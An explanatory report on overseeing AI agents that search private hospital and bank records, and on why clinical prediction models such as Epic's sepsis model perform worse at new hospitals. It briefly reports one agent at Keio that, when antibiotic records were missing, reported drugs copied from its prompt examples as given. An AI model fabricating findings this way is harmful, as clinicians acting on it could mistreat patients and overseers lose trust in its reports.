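# Oversight of AI agents that search private records in hospitals and banks

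## What are these agents, and what does it mean to oversee them?

Hospitals and banks hold large collections of records that almost no outsiders can read, such as patient charts, client files, internal policies and correspondence. In the last few years, some have connected language models to these records so that a doctor or bank employee can ask a question in ordinary words and get an answer that cites the underlying documents. The more capable of these systems are AI agents, meaning language models that plan steps and call tools, such as a record search, to complete a task for a user. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of the 2026 oversight report from the self-regulator of US brokerage firms, defines agents more broadly as systems that can plan, decide and act for a user without predefined rules. That definition would include agents that move money, while the agents discussed here mostly read records.

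A private corpus is a set of an institution's records that neither the public nor the model's developer can see. A developer can test a model on public or invented documents before selling it, but not on the charts of a hospital that has never shared them. The hospital therefore has to check for itself whether the agent finds the right facts in those charts.

Most of a hospital's private records are in its electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds each patient's notes, results, orders and medications. Epic is the largest US EHR vendor. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard format for exchanging health records between systems, with named fields for things like an allergy or a lab result. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) lists referral records and organ transplant information among the data that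 does not arrive in FHIR format at Stanford. A bank's client file is usually a less structured collection of identity documents, contracts, forms, memos and emails.

Retrieval means finding the documents or data fields that bear on a question and passing them to the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works well for prose, but *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) points out that it works less well for lab values because the conversion often loses magnitudes and units. An agent can use RAG as one tool among several.

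### Automation, chat and agent

People apply the word "agent" to at least three designs, which differ in who decides what the model reads.

- A fixed automation runs the same prompt on the same kinds of data for every patient or client. The institution knows the task in advance and can prepare a test for it.
- In a chat over one chart, the user picks the chart, and often the date range and types of document. The software loads that material into the model, and the user can then ask anything.
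- An agent that chooses its own searches gets a question and a set of tools. The model decides which tool to call and with what dates or terms, reads the result, and decides whether to search again.

Stanford's ChatEHR offers the first two. Product labels don't help much in telling the designs apart. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes "autonomous" agents that summarise charts for transfer nurses and discharge planners at ECU Health in North Carolina, but on that description they look closer to fixed automations. The third design is the hardest to oversee because the model's choice of search can also be wrong, and the user may never see that choice.

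### A doctor's question

A doctor at Duke Health in North Carolina who wants to know whether a patient has ever reacted to penicillin can use Scout, an agent of the third kind. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout in some detail.

The doctor logs in to Epic, opens the patient's chart and starts Scout from a menu there. Duke gives access only to staff who have finished a training course of about 11 minutes. Scout works on that one chart and carries nothing over from one task to the next.

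Next the doctor sets a time range, which matters a good deal for a question with "ever" in it. The median task cost $1.51 over a patient's whole history and $0.13 over 30 days. Between May and July 2026, Duke gradually replaced the all-time option with a two-year window, though users can still search the whole history by entering the dates themselves. If a nurse wrote up a rash in 2019, a search of the last two years will miss that note. The doctor can also include records from other hospitals, which may contain the only mention of a reaction that happened elsewhere.

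Then the model chooses its tools. Yeh and colleagues say only that Scout retrieves information in several steps from notes, lab results, medications, pathology and imaging. Masayoshi and colleagues describe the process in more detail for a smaller system at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools that Anthropic introduced. The software lists the available tools and sends the prompt to the model. The model names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a patient number and two dates. The tool runs a ready-made database query and returns the result, and the model either answers or makes another call.

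One of the five tools in Keio's system returns the patient's sex, date of birth, recorded allergies and latest body measurements. The model would presumably call that tool to answer the penicillin question. But if a doctor described hives in a discharge note and nobody updated the allergy field, none of the five tools would find it, because they don't read free text. (Scout does search the notes.) Keio's tools also read a copy of the record that the hospital refreshes every 24 hours, so a reaction recorded this morning might not be in it yet.

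The model then has to select the relevant passages from the search results. These may mention a family member's allergy, which is not the patient's, or nausea after a tablet, which may or may not be what the doctor means by a reaction. In the Keio tests, on eight patients and six tasks, the model always called the right tool. However, it sometimes set date ranges too wide or too narrow, or misread long results, for instance by counting cultures from other samples when the task covered only blood cultures.

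Scout then writes its answer, with a citation for each claim. Selecting a citation opens an "evidence card" that shows the source note or data point. The median response took 39.9 seconds, and one in ten took more than two and a half minutes. Missing data are a particular danger at this stage. When antibiotic records were unavailable at Keio, the model once took two drugs from the examples in its prompt and reported them as given.

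The last stage is use. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so the doctor decides whether to prescribe after reading the answer and, if they choose, opening the evidence card.

### A bank employee's question

A bank employee reviewing a client asks which exceptions the client's file contains. An exception is a place where the file doesn't meet the bank's own rules, such as an expired passport, a missing signature or a loan above the policy limit. Public descriptions of bank systems are much less detailed than those of the systems at Duke and Keio, so the steps below are based on an analogy with hospitals.

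Either the employee or the agent logs in. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, reports that the bank BNY has 134 "digital employees" with their own login credentials, each with a human manager responsible for training and quality control. The agent then needs at least two tools, one for the client's documents and one for the policy manual, because it finds exceptions by comparing the documents with the rules. It searches both, pairs each requirement with the document that should meet it, and returns a list of mismatches with references. The employee requests any missing documents or signs off the file. Saurack describes similar real projects at Goldman Sachs, which is building agents for client vetting and onboarding with Anthropic, and at Citigroup, which has internal tools for policy and document work.

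Citations let a user check what an agent found, but they are nearly useless for checking what it missed. This is a problem for the bank's question, because many exceptions are things missing from the records. An agent can cite the page that shows an expired passport, but for a form that nobody filed, it can cite only the rule that requires the form and a list of the places it searched. The doctor has the same problem when the answer is "no recorded reaction".

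### Precision, recall and F1

Two standard measures distinguish these errors. Suppose a chart contains 10 notes relevant to the penicillin question, and the agent returns 8 notes, of which 6 are relevant.

Precision is the share of returned notes that are relevant: 6 / 8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of relevant notes that the agent returned: 6 / 10 = 0.60. Clinicians know both under other names, and call recall sensitivity and precision positive predictive value. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

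F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either is low. If 10 of the chart's 500 notes are relevant and the agent returns all 500, recall is 1.0, precision is 10 / 500 = 0.02, and F1 is about 0.04.

F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, but they aren't equally bad when the search is for a drug reaction. The doctor loses a minute reading the 2 irrelevant notes, while one of the 4 missing notes might describe the patient's throat closing. It therefore helps to ask for recall whenever someone quotes only a single score. Recall also takes more work to measure. A reader can estimate precision from the 8 notes that came back, but someone has to go through the whole chart to know that there were 10 relevant notes.

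### How widely institutions use them

Nobody has a reliable count of these agents. In March, Ross (2026) wrote in *AI agents are rapidly spreading in health care, but validation is lacking* that they were multiplying faster than anyone could count them. The most reliable numbers come from single hospitals. Yeh and colleagues report that 2,635 people at Duke gave Scout 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patient records between 10 September 2025 and 6 August 2026. Two thirds of them started in the 29 days after 9 July 2026, when Duke opened Scout to 8,306 provider accounts. About 40% of tasks asked for a summary or synthesis, and 16% asked for one or a few documented facts, like the penicillin question.

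Other health systems are adopting similar tools, though it is usually unclear from public descriptions which of the three designs they use. Trang (2026), in *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records*, reported that about 70 clinicians at Penn Medicine were testing a tool called Chart Hero in January, and described a similar homegrown system in Brussels. Hospitals said they built their own tools partly so that they could examine the error rate. By 20 August, several large systems were rolling out such chatbots, according to STAT's *How health systems are embracing chatbots to query and summarize patient records* (2026). Hospitals can also buy a tool. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that they could connect Epic to ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings Epic Health Records to ChatGPT for Clinicians*.

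Surveys are broader but less trustworthy. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reported in October on a poll of 250 health security and AI strategy officials. According to the poll, 28% of health organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. On a separate question, 72% of the leaders said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval; the match with the sum of the first two figures is a coincidence. The 72% includes AI tools of any kind and counts leaders who report the practice, so it does not mean that 72% of agents lack approval. The survey's sponsor, Imprivata, sells software that manages agents' access to health records, so it gains if hospitals worry about unapproved AI.

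The figure usually cited for banks is that 51% were piloting agents. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* takes it from a Reuters report of 13 July 2026, which credits a KPMG survey from June. KPMG has an interest too, because it advises banks on agents. A KPMG pulse survey of 204 US business leaders, conducted between 28 April and 25 May, put agent deployment at banks at 39% (KPMG, 2026). The figures may differ just because one counts pilots and the other counts deployments.

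Neither figure shows what the agents do. In its 2026 report, FINRA found that the top use of generative AI among its member firms is "Summarization and Information Extraction", which means condensing long texts and pulling specific facts out of unstructured documents. The bank employee's question calls for similar work, but the finding covers generative AI in general, and FINRA's members are brokerage firms. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 7 December 2026) reports that FINRA has since issued a 2027 report, which discusses AI agents again. According to Banking Dive, when the consultancy Capgemini asked about agents specifically, 75% of banks named customer service, and three in five used agents for loan processing and customer onboarding. Agents that read client files are probably common in banks by now, but none of the surveys cited here measured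 how many banks use them.

### The four tasks of oversight

Overseeing an agent involves four tasks, and an agent introduced without approval is likely to escape all of them. Testing means measuring, before staff rely on the agent, how often it finds the right facts in the institution's own records and how often it misses or makes up facts. Restricting means limiting which records the agent can read and which tools it can call, for each user and task. Recording means keeping a protected log so that a reviewer can later reconstruct who or what read which record, when and why. Checking means catching wrong or incomplete answers during daily use, before a doctor prescribes or a bank signs off a file because of them.

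## Why do clinical models that work at one hospital fail at another?

Hospitals have good reason to test software on their own records, because many have installed clinical prediction models that performed much less well on their patients than they had where they were developed, where they did well. A clinical prediction model uses data from a patient's record to score the risk of an event such as sepsis, readmission or death. These models are much simpler than an agent like Duke's Scout, which searches charts and writes answers, but researchers have spent years measuring how they perform on records they weren't built on.

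External validation tests a model on data from an institution that did not supply its training data. Transport failure is a drop in performance when a model moves from one institution to another. According to Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and it failed on outside data. They define a site as a place and a time, so a model can also fail at the hospital where it worked a few years earlier.

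### AUROC

Most of the results below are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A model with an AUROC of 0.5 does no better than a coin flip, and one with an AUROC of 1.0 ranks every such pair correctly.

Suppose a model gives two patients with sepsis scores of 40 and 10, and three patients without it scores of 20, 8 and 5. Matching each patient with sepsis to each patient without it gives six pairs. The 40 is higher than all three scores from patients without sepsis, while the 10 is higher than the 8 and the 5 but lower than the 20. The model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5 / 6, or about 0.83.

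The AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't depend on the cut-off at which a hospital sends an alert, which makes it convenient for comparing hospitals. For the same reason, a nurse can't use it to work out how many of the alerts will be false.

### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Every 15 minutes the software calculated a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and a hospital could alert staff when the score reached a cut-off. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

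Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital from 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of its alerts were correct. The model also added little to what doctors were already doing, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

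Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave this explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and removed alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Another group later got 0.83 for version 1 with a definition based on diagnosis codes, which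 fits Singh's explanation.

Differences in definitions can't explain all of the variation in performance. In a single study of version 1 at nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

### The meta-analysis of Epic's tools

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2018 and August 2025, that externally validated Epic's prediction tools. It averages the results for each tool that had more than one study.

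| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The sepsis model's average covers 11 sites and 922,754 patients, with heterogeneity (I²) of 99.7%. I² estimates how much of the spread between sites comes from real differences rather than chance. With tens of thousands of patients at each site, chance produces almost no spread, so even modest differences between hospitals would push I² close to 100%. The range of 0.54 to 0.72 is more informative, because a hospital that installed version 1 expecting the average of 0.65 might have got a model barely better than random guessing.

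The number of sites also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Nine of the 11 sites come from the nine-hospital study, and the other two both come from tests at the University of Michigan.

The deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, almost matched Epic's figure on average, but its individual results ranged from 0.63 in a group of patients with COVID to 0.85 at a hospital in the Yale New Haven system. A particular hospital therefore can't use a good average to predict how well the index will work there.

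### Version 2 and Epic's reply

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different method called gradient-boosted trees, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Epic trained this version on cases identified by Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Sepsis-3 is a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure. A hospital can also tune the model on its own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

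*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases. In the table, specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the model raises no alert.

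| Health system | Sepsis prevalence | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Specificity | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 20% |

Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the sites, and version 2 scored higher at every one. These figures may somewhat overstate the model's performance, because it was already sending alerts during the study, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis.

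The four systems can't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because all of them tuned the model. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. They got an AUROC of 0.86, well within the range of the tuned sites. This is limited evidence from one regional system, but the new method and the better definition may account for a good part of the gain.

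The Boston figure also depends heavily on what counts as one prediction. The researchers used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for the others. When they evaluated the predictions hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUROC fell to 0.62 on the same patients. To compare its own result with a vendor's, a hospital needs to know which method the vendor used.

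Epic cited version 2 in its reply to the meta-analysis. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the studies mostly covered first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). The spokesperson said that the current sepsis model has built-in tools for local tuning and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems. The spokesperson added that the paper's central finding, that models benefit from local validation and customisation, agrees with Epic's guidance to customers.

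The point about older models is fair, but it doesn't help hospitals that still use them. In August 2025 Epic counted more than 100 organisations using version 1 and 95 using version 2. The study at four health systems is only partly reassuring, since Wong and colleagues stress how much the sites differed and tell hospitals to check the model on their own patients.

### Prevalence and false alerts

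A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is the precision of the alerts, and it depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At Michigan, the model had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83, and sepsis occurred in 4.1% of stays. At those rates, 410 of every 10,000 stays would involve sepsis, and the model would flag 60% of them, or 246. It would also flag 17% of the other 9,590 stays, or about 1,630. So 246 of 1,876 alerts would be correct, or about 13%.

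If prevalence falls to 1.8% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, sepsis occurs in 180 of 10,000 stays and the model catches 108 of those cases. The other 9,820 stays produce 1,669 false alerts, so 108 of 1,777 alerts are correct, or about 6%. The share of correct alerts has halved because there are fewer cases to find, although the model still distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it equally well.

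The 6% figure is hypothetical. MetroHealth's actual prevalence was 1.8%, but 20% of its alerts were correct, because specificity there was 0.96, with roughly 400 false alerts per 10,000 stays. A hospital can't calculate its own false alerts by combining its local prevalence with another hospital's sensitivity and specificity, because all three can differ between sites.

### Copying a threshold

The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan copied Emory's cut-off, its staff would get no alert for patients whose scores peaked between 14 and 36. The model would catch fewer than 60% of cases, perhaps far fewer. Staff might even welcome getting fewer alerts, a larger share of which would probably be right, but reviewing those alerts would not reveal the missed patients.

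If Emory copied Michigan's cut-off of 14, it would catch more than 60% of cases but send more false alerts, and staff tend to ignore alerts when too many are false. Epic suggests a cut-off of 25 for a first evaluation and lets each health system make the final choice. At the Boston hospitals, a cut-off of 25 caught 62% of cases. It would catch fewer than 60% at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems in the table.

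Tuning probably explains some of this, because it gives each site its own version of the model. A score of 25 is calculated differently at Michigan and at Emory, and at neither does it mean a 25% risk. Differences between patients also matter. Patel and colleagues compare two tests of Epic's end-of-life index at a cut-off of 45. It predicted 63% of deaths among people with metastatic cancer at Stanford, and 23% among adults aged 65 or older in the southeastern US.

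### Causes the developer controls

Lasko and colleagues trace every failure of a model at a new site to a difference between its training data and the data at that site, because a hospital's peculiarities can affect a model only through the data. They separate causes that a developer can control from those that arise from how hospitals produce their data.

An overfit model relies on patterns that exist only by chance in its training data. If most sepsis patients in a small training set happened to arrive on a Tuesday, for example, the model would give higher scores to Tuesday arrivals everywhere. A developer can usually catch this by testing the model on other patients from the same hospital.

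Leakage is harder to notice. It occurs when the training data include information that the model won't have when its predictions are needed. Version 1 of the sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test that counted only predictions from before treatment began. The AUROC of version 1 fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. An ordinary test at the developer's own hospital can miss the problem because the test data contain the same leak.

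A model can appear to fail at a new hospital because that hospital defines the outcome differently. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and scored the results against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition. The 0.09 gap is nearly as large as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of the four health systems above, so hospitals should check that they define sepsis the same way before comparing AUROCs.

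Lasko and colleagues add that a model can fail because people use it to answer a question it wasn't built for, a cause that is easy to mistake for bad data. Researchers in 1997 trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would survive with normal hospital care, but they wanted to know which patients could safely go home. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. Anyone who used the model's scores to decide whom to send home would have picked some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

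### Causes in the data

The remaining causes would exist even if the developer made no mistakes.

- Population: The nine-hospital study found that version 1 did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to tell apart from everything else that is wrong with a very sick patient.
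- Prevalence: Diet, genes and exposure to medicines vary from place to place, so heart attacks are more common in some populations than in others. A model that learned its risks in one population will put them too high or too low in another. This is fairly easy to correct in simple models.
- Measurement: A model that read three-dimensional scans of the retina made errors in 5.5% of referral decisions on its original type of scanner and 46% on another type. Its developers then retrained only the part that identified layers of tissue in the scan, and the error rate on the new scanner fell to 3%.
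- Local practice: Version 2 of the sepsis model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a complete blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they run one. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory for this reason and 30.1% at Michigan. Their results leave out these patients, who in practice would have had no reliable warning.
- Coding: Two hospitals can both use LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests, and still give different codes to equivalent tests. A model that looks for one code will then find no result at the other hospital.

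Lasko and colleagues count differences in coding among the causes of failure that a developer controls, because someone can map one hospital's codes to another's. This assumes the developer can see the new hospital's records. When those records are private, the hospital has to do the mapping or at least check it.

Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that compares how much developers' mistakes and causes in the data contribute to transport failure, though they suspect that the data is behind many failures. The answer matters for oversight because if developers' mistakes were mostly to blame, a hospital could largely rely on a vendor that had proved careful, but careful development isn't enough if the causes are mostly in the data. Adding a second hospital's records to the training data usually fixes performance at that hospital, but the model's performance at a third can again be close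 to random.

Lasko and colleagues expect that a model without site-specific information would transfer better between hospitals but predict less well at all of them. A model can learn that a doctor ordered a test at the weekend, or that a particular machine took an X-ray, and these details help it predict. Radiologists, too, want to know who ordered a scan and why.

### A failure with shared measurements

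Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, examined whether a model would work at another site if it used only measurements that both sites record. They trained a model to estimate blood pressure from other data, using 7,167 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. They then tested it on 1,060 patients from eICU, a database that covers many US hospitals.

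Their measure was R-squared. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means that the model does no better than giving every patient the average blood pressure of the group. Below 0, the average would have been the better guess. For systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, R-squared was 0.248 in the Boston data and −0.024 in the outside data.

The researchers tested whether missing data explained this, since eICU lacked 6 of the model's 22 inputs and they had filled the gaps with typical values. They trained another model on 16 inputs that both databases record, such as age, heart rate and sodium, but its R-squared still fell from 0.214 in the Boston data to −0.115 outside it. They also tried recalibration, which rescales a model's predictions without changing the model. In that test, R-squared rose from −0.170 to 0.024, so the model still explained only about 2%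 of the variation.

Azam and Singh's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the barriers between institutions are fundamental. The model was poor to begin with, and 1,060 patients is a small test. They also fitted the recalibration on Boston data, so they didn't test how well the model would work if a hospital recalibrated it on its own patients.

The comparison between the two models also has a problem, because they must have been tested on different patients. The 16-input model had a lower R-squared on outside data but also a smaller typical error (17.32 mmHg against 18.69), and on the same patients a smaller error of this kind always gives a higher R-squared. The study does show that using shared, familiar inputs does not guarantee that a model will work at another hospital, but it doesn't show that removing the missing data made things worse.

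Most models are not tested on data from other hospitals. Azam and Singh cite a review of 572 studies of prediction in intensive care, of which only 84 (14.7%) included such a test.

### Sepsis Watch

Some models work well at other hospitals. Duke University Hospital trained a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch on its own patients from October 2014 to December 2015 and has used it since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, apparently without retraining. The test used 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments, two attached to hospitals and two freestanding.

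The model's AUROC was 0.919 and 0.906 at the two departments attached to hospitals, and 0.960 and 0.928 at the other two. At Duke, its AUROC had been 0.882 for patients from the training period and 0.943 for later patients. So the model did about as well in another state, five years later and during a pandemic, as it had at Duke. Its results were also similar for Black and white patients within each department.

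Even a single threshold worked reasonably well across the four departments. According to the preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a threshold of 0.6 caught between 82% and 91% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 20% of alerts were correct. The department with the best AUROC, 0.960, had the lowest share of correct alerts because only about 1% of its patients had sepsis, compared with nearly 4% at the two departments attached to hospitals.

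This is strong evidence that clinical models don't always fail at a new hospital, but the test was easier than Michigan's test of version 1 of the Epic model. Valan and colleagues looked only at the first 36 hours after a patient arrived at an emergency department, when sepsis is easier to predict than later in a stay. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 of the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.90 for predictions in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The Summa test also used a definition of sepsis from the team's earlier work, whereas the Michigan researchers replaced Epic's definition with their own.

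The four departments belong to one health system, so they probably share many habits of testing and record-keeping. The researchers tested the model only on past records, not in live use at Summa, and several of them come from the Duke institute that developed it. The results are somewhat encouraging for a community hospital that wants a sepsis alert for its emergency department, but much less relevant to a cancer centre with a large intensive care unit.

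## Does that evidence apply to language-model agents reading unfamiliar records?

The failures of sepsis models at new hospitals don't prove that agents will fail there too, because agents read the records instead of calculating a risk from a fixed list of inputs. The argument that agents have a similar problem goes like this:

1. Hospitals differ in how they document care.
2. Whether an agent finds a fact depends on how staff documented it.
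3. So an agent will find facts more reliably at some hospitals than at others.

There is good evidence that hospitals document care differently, and some evidence that this affects what software finds. It doesn't quite follow that a language-model agent would perform better at one hospital than at another, because the two might differ only in ways that don't matter to a language model, such as the order of headings in a discharge summary. Any difference in performance could also be small, and few people would worry if an agent found 95% of relevant notes at one hospital and 93% at another.

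None of the studies below ran the same search agent on live charts at several hospitals, which would be the most direct test. They tested simpler language-model systems, or agents on research databases. In most of them, performance dropped on the second set of records, usually by much less than it did for the worst older models. But something besides the hospital nearly always changed too.

### How documentation differs

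*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared discharge summaries from two Taiwanese hospitals, one in Kaohsiung and one in Taitung. Both use HL7 CDA, a standard that divides a clinical document into named sections. At Kaohsiung, more than half of the summaries contained all five sections that matter most for coding diagnoses: discharge diagnosis, medical history, operation note, pathology report and course of treatment. The most common combination at Taitung lacked the operation note and the pathology report. Kaohsiung's doctors also put most diagnoses in the discharge diagnosis section, whereas at Taitung the relevant clues were scattered across the summary. The sections had the same names at both hospitals, but doctors filled them in differently. FHIR probably has the same limitation for free text.

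Hospitals also differ in the terms they use and in how they record diagnoses. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) lists terms from notes at Texas Children's Hospital, such as "TCH" for the hospital, "Mark Wallace Tower" for a building and "CC OR" for an operating room. According to *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* (Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026), doctors in Bern often list a stroke patient's other conditions together in a section on risk factors instead of recording each as a separate diagnosis.

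A hospital's new records can also differ from its older ones. Miller and colleagues (2023) studied two Mayo Clinic sites that moved to a new electronic health record system. They found that the structure and wording of notes differed considerably between the old and new systems, enough to affect how well text-reading software built for one worked on the other.

### Documentation and retrieval

An agent can't use a note that its search never returns, so search is a natural place to look for effects of documentation. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, tested this step on its own. Mikkelsen compared 10 embedding models, which convert text to numbers in RAG, plus two variants, on three collections of 500 documents each: dictated medical transcriptions, published case reports, and synthetic notes written by a language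 model. The software had to find each document from two queries, one made of keywords and one in sentences. Mikkelsen also tried four ways of splitting documents into passages, for a total of 288 combinations of model, collection, query type, and splitting method.

The score was the mean reciprocal rank. Each search scores 1 divided by the rank of the right document, or 0 if that document isn't in the top ten. For example, three searches that put the right document first, fourth and outside the top ten score 1, 0.25 and 0, for a mean of 0.42.

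Mikkelsen then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from each source. In the table, a "combination" covers effects that depend on two factors together, such as when the best model for transcriptions is not the best for case reports.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Embedding model | 40.8% |
| Document type | 24.6% |
| Query format | 19.2% |
| Combination of document type and query format | 5.2% |
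| Combination of model and document type | 4.0% |
| Combination of model and query format | 2.9% |
| Way of splitting documents, with its combinations | 0.7% |
| Unexplained | 2.7% |

Document type, query format and their combination account for 49.0%, and the model and its combinations with those two for 47.6%. Mikkelsen concludes that context matters about as much as the choice of model, so institutions should test search software on their own documents.

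However, most of the 24.6% for document type seems to come from the synthetic notes. When Mikkelsen split documents into short passages, the average score was 0.24 on synthetic notes, compared with 0.58 on transcriptions and 0.54 on case reports, both of which were written by people.

The changes in ranking are more convincing. With keyword queries, the embedding model that did best on the transcriptions scored 0.77 on them and 0.46 on the case reports. BM25, a decades-old method that matches words instead of meanings, scored 0.69 on the transcriptions and 0.88 on the case reports. An institution that chose its search method by testing on transcriptions would have made a poor choice for case reports.

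The collections differ in genre but not in institution, and none contains actual hospital records. Mikkelsen built each query from the document it was supposed to find, and the sentence queries were often the document's own opening lines, which makes word matching unusually easy. The models ranked mostly the same in a second test, whose queries shared fewer words with their targets. Comparing the collections to a hospital chart by size is also misleading. A thick chart can hold 500 notes, but they all concern one patient and repeat the same conditions and drugs, so a rare word is much less likely to single out the right note.

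One model's score on the case reports rose from 0.23 with keyword queries to 0.88 with queries written as sentences. An agent writes its own queries and can rephrase one that returns nothing useful, which a fixed search can't do. This ability helps less when a search returns something plausible but incomplete, because the agent then has no reason to try again.

### The case against the analogy

A sepsis model learns from the records of one or a few hospitals, so it can pick up patterns that don't hold elsewhere. A general language model learns from an enormous range of text and reads a particular chart only when someone asks a question about it. It can't have overfitted to a hospital whose records it wasn't trained on. Leakage is also much less of a worry, because the agent is checking whether something is in the chart, such as a penicillin reaction, rather than forecasting an outcome.

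Differences in prevalence also matter less. If penicillin reactions are half as common at another hospital, a note that describes one is no harder to read. (As with sepsis alerts, though, a larger share of the agent's positive reports would be false.)

Language models can also handle unfamiliar wording. Palacios and colleagues tested this on de-identification, the removal of names, dates and other identifying details from notes. Stanford's TiDE, a system that relies on name recognition and fixed patterns, found 48% of phone and pager numbers at Texas Children's. The four best language models found about 97% on average, because they could use the surrounding text to identify what a four-digit number was. TiDE ran without the list of patient details it normally uses, but that list is less useful for finding staff pager numbers.

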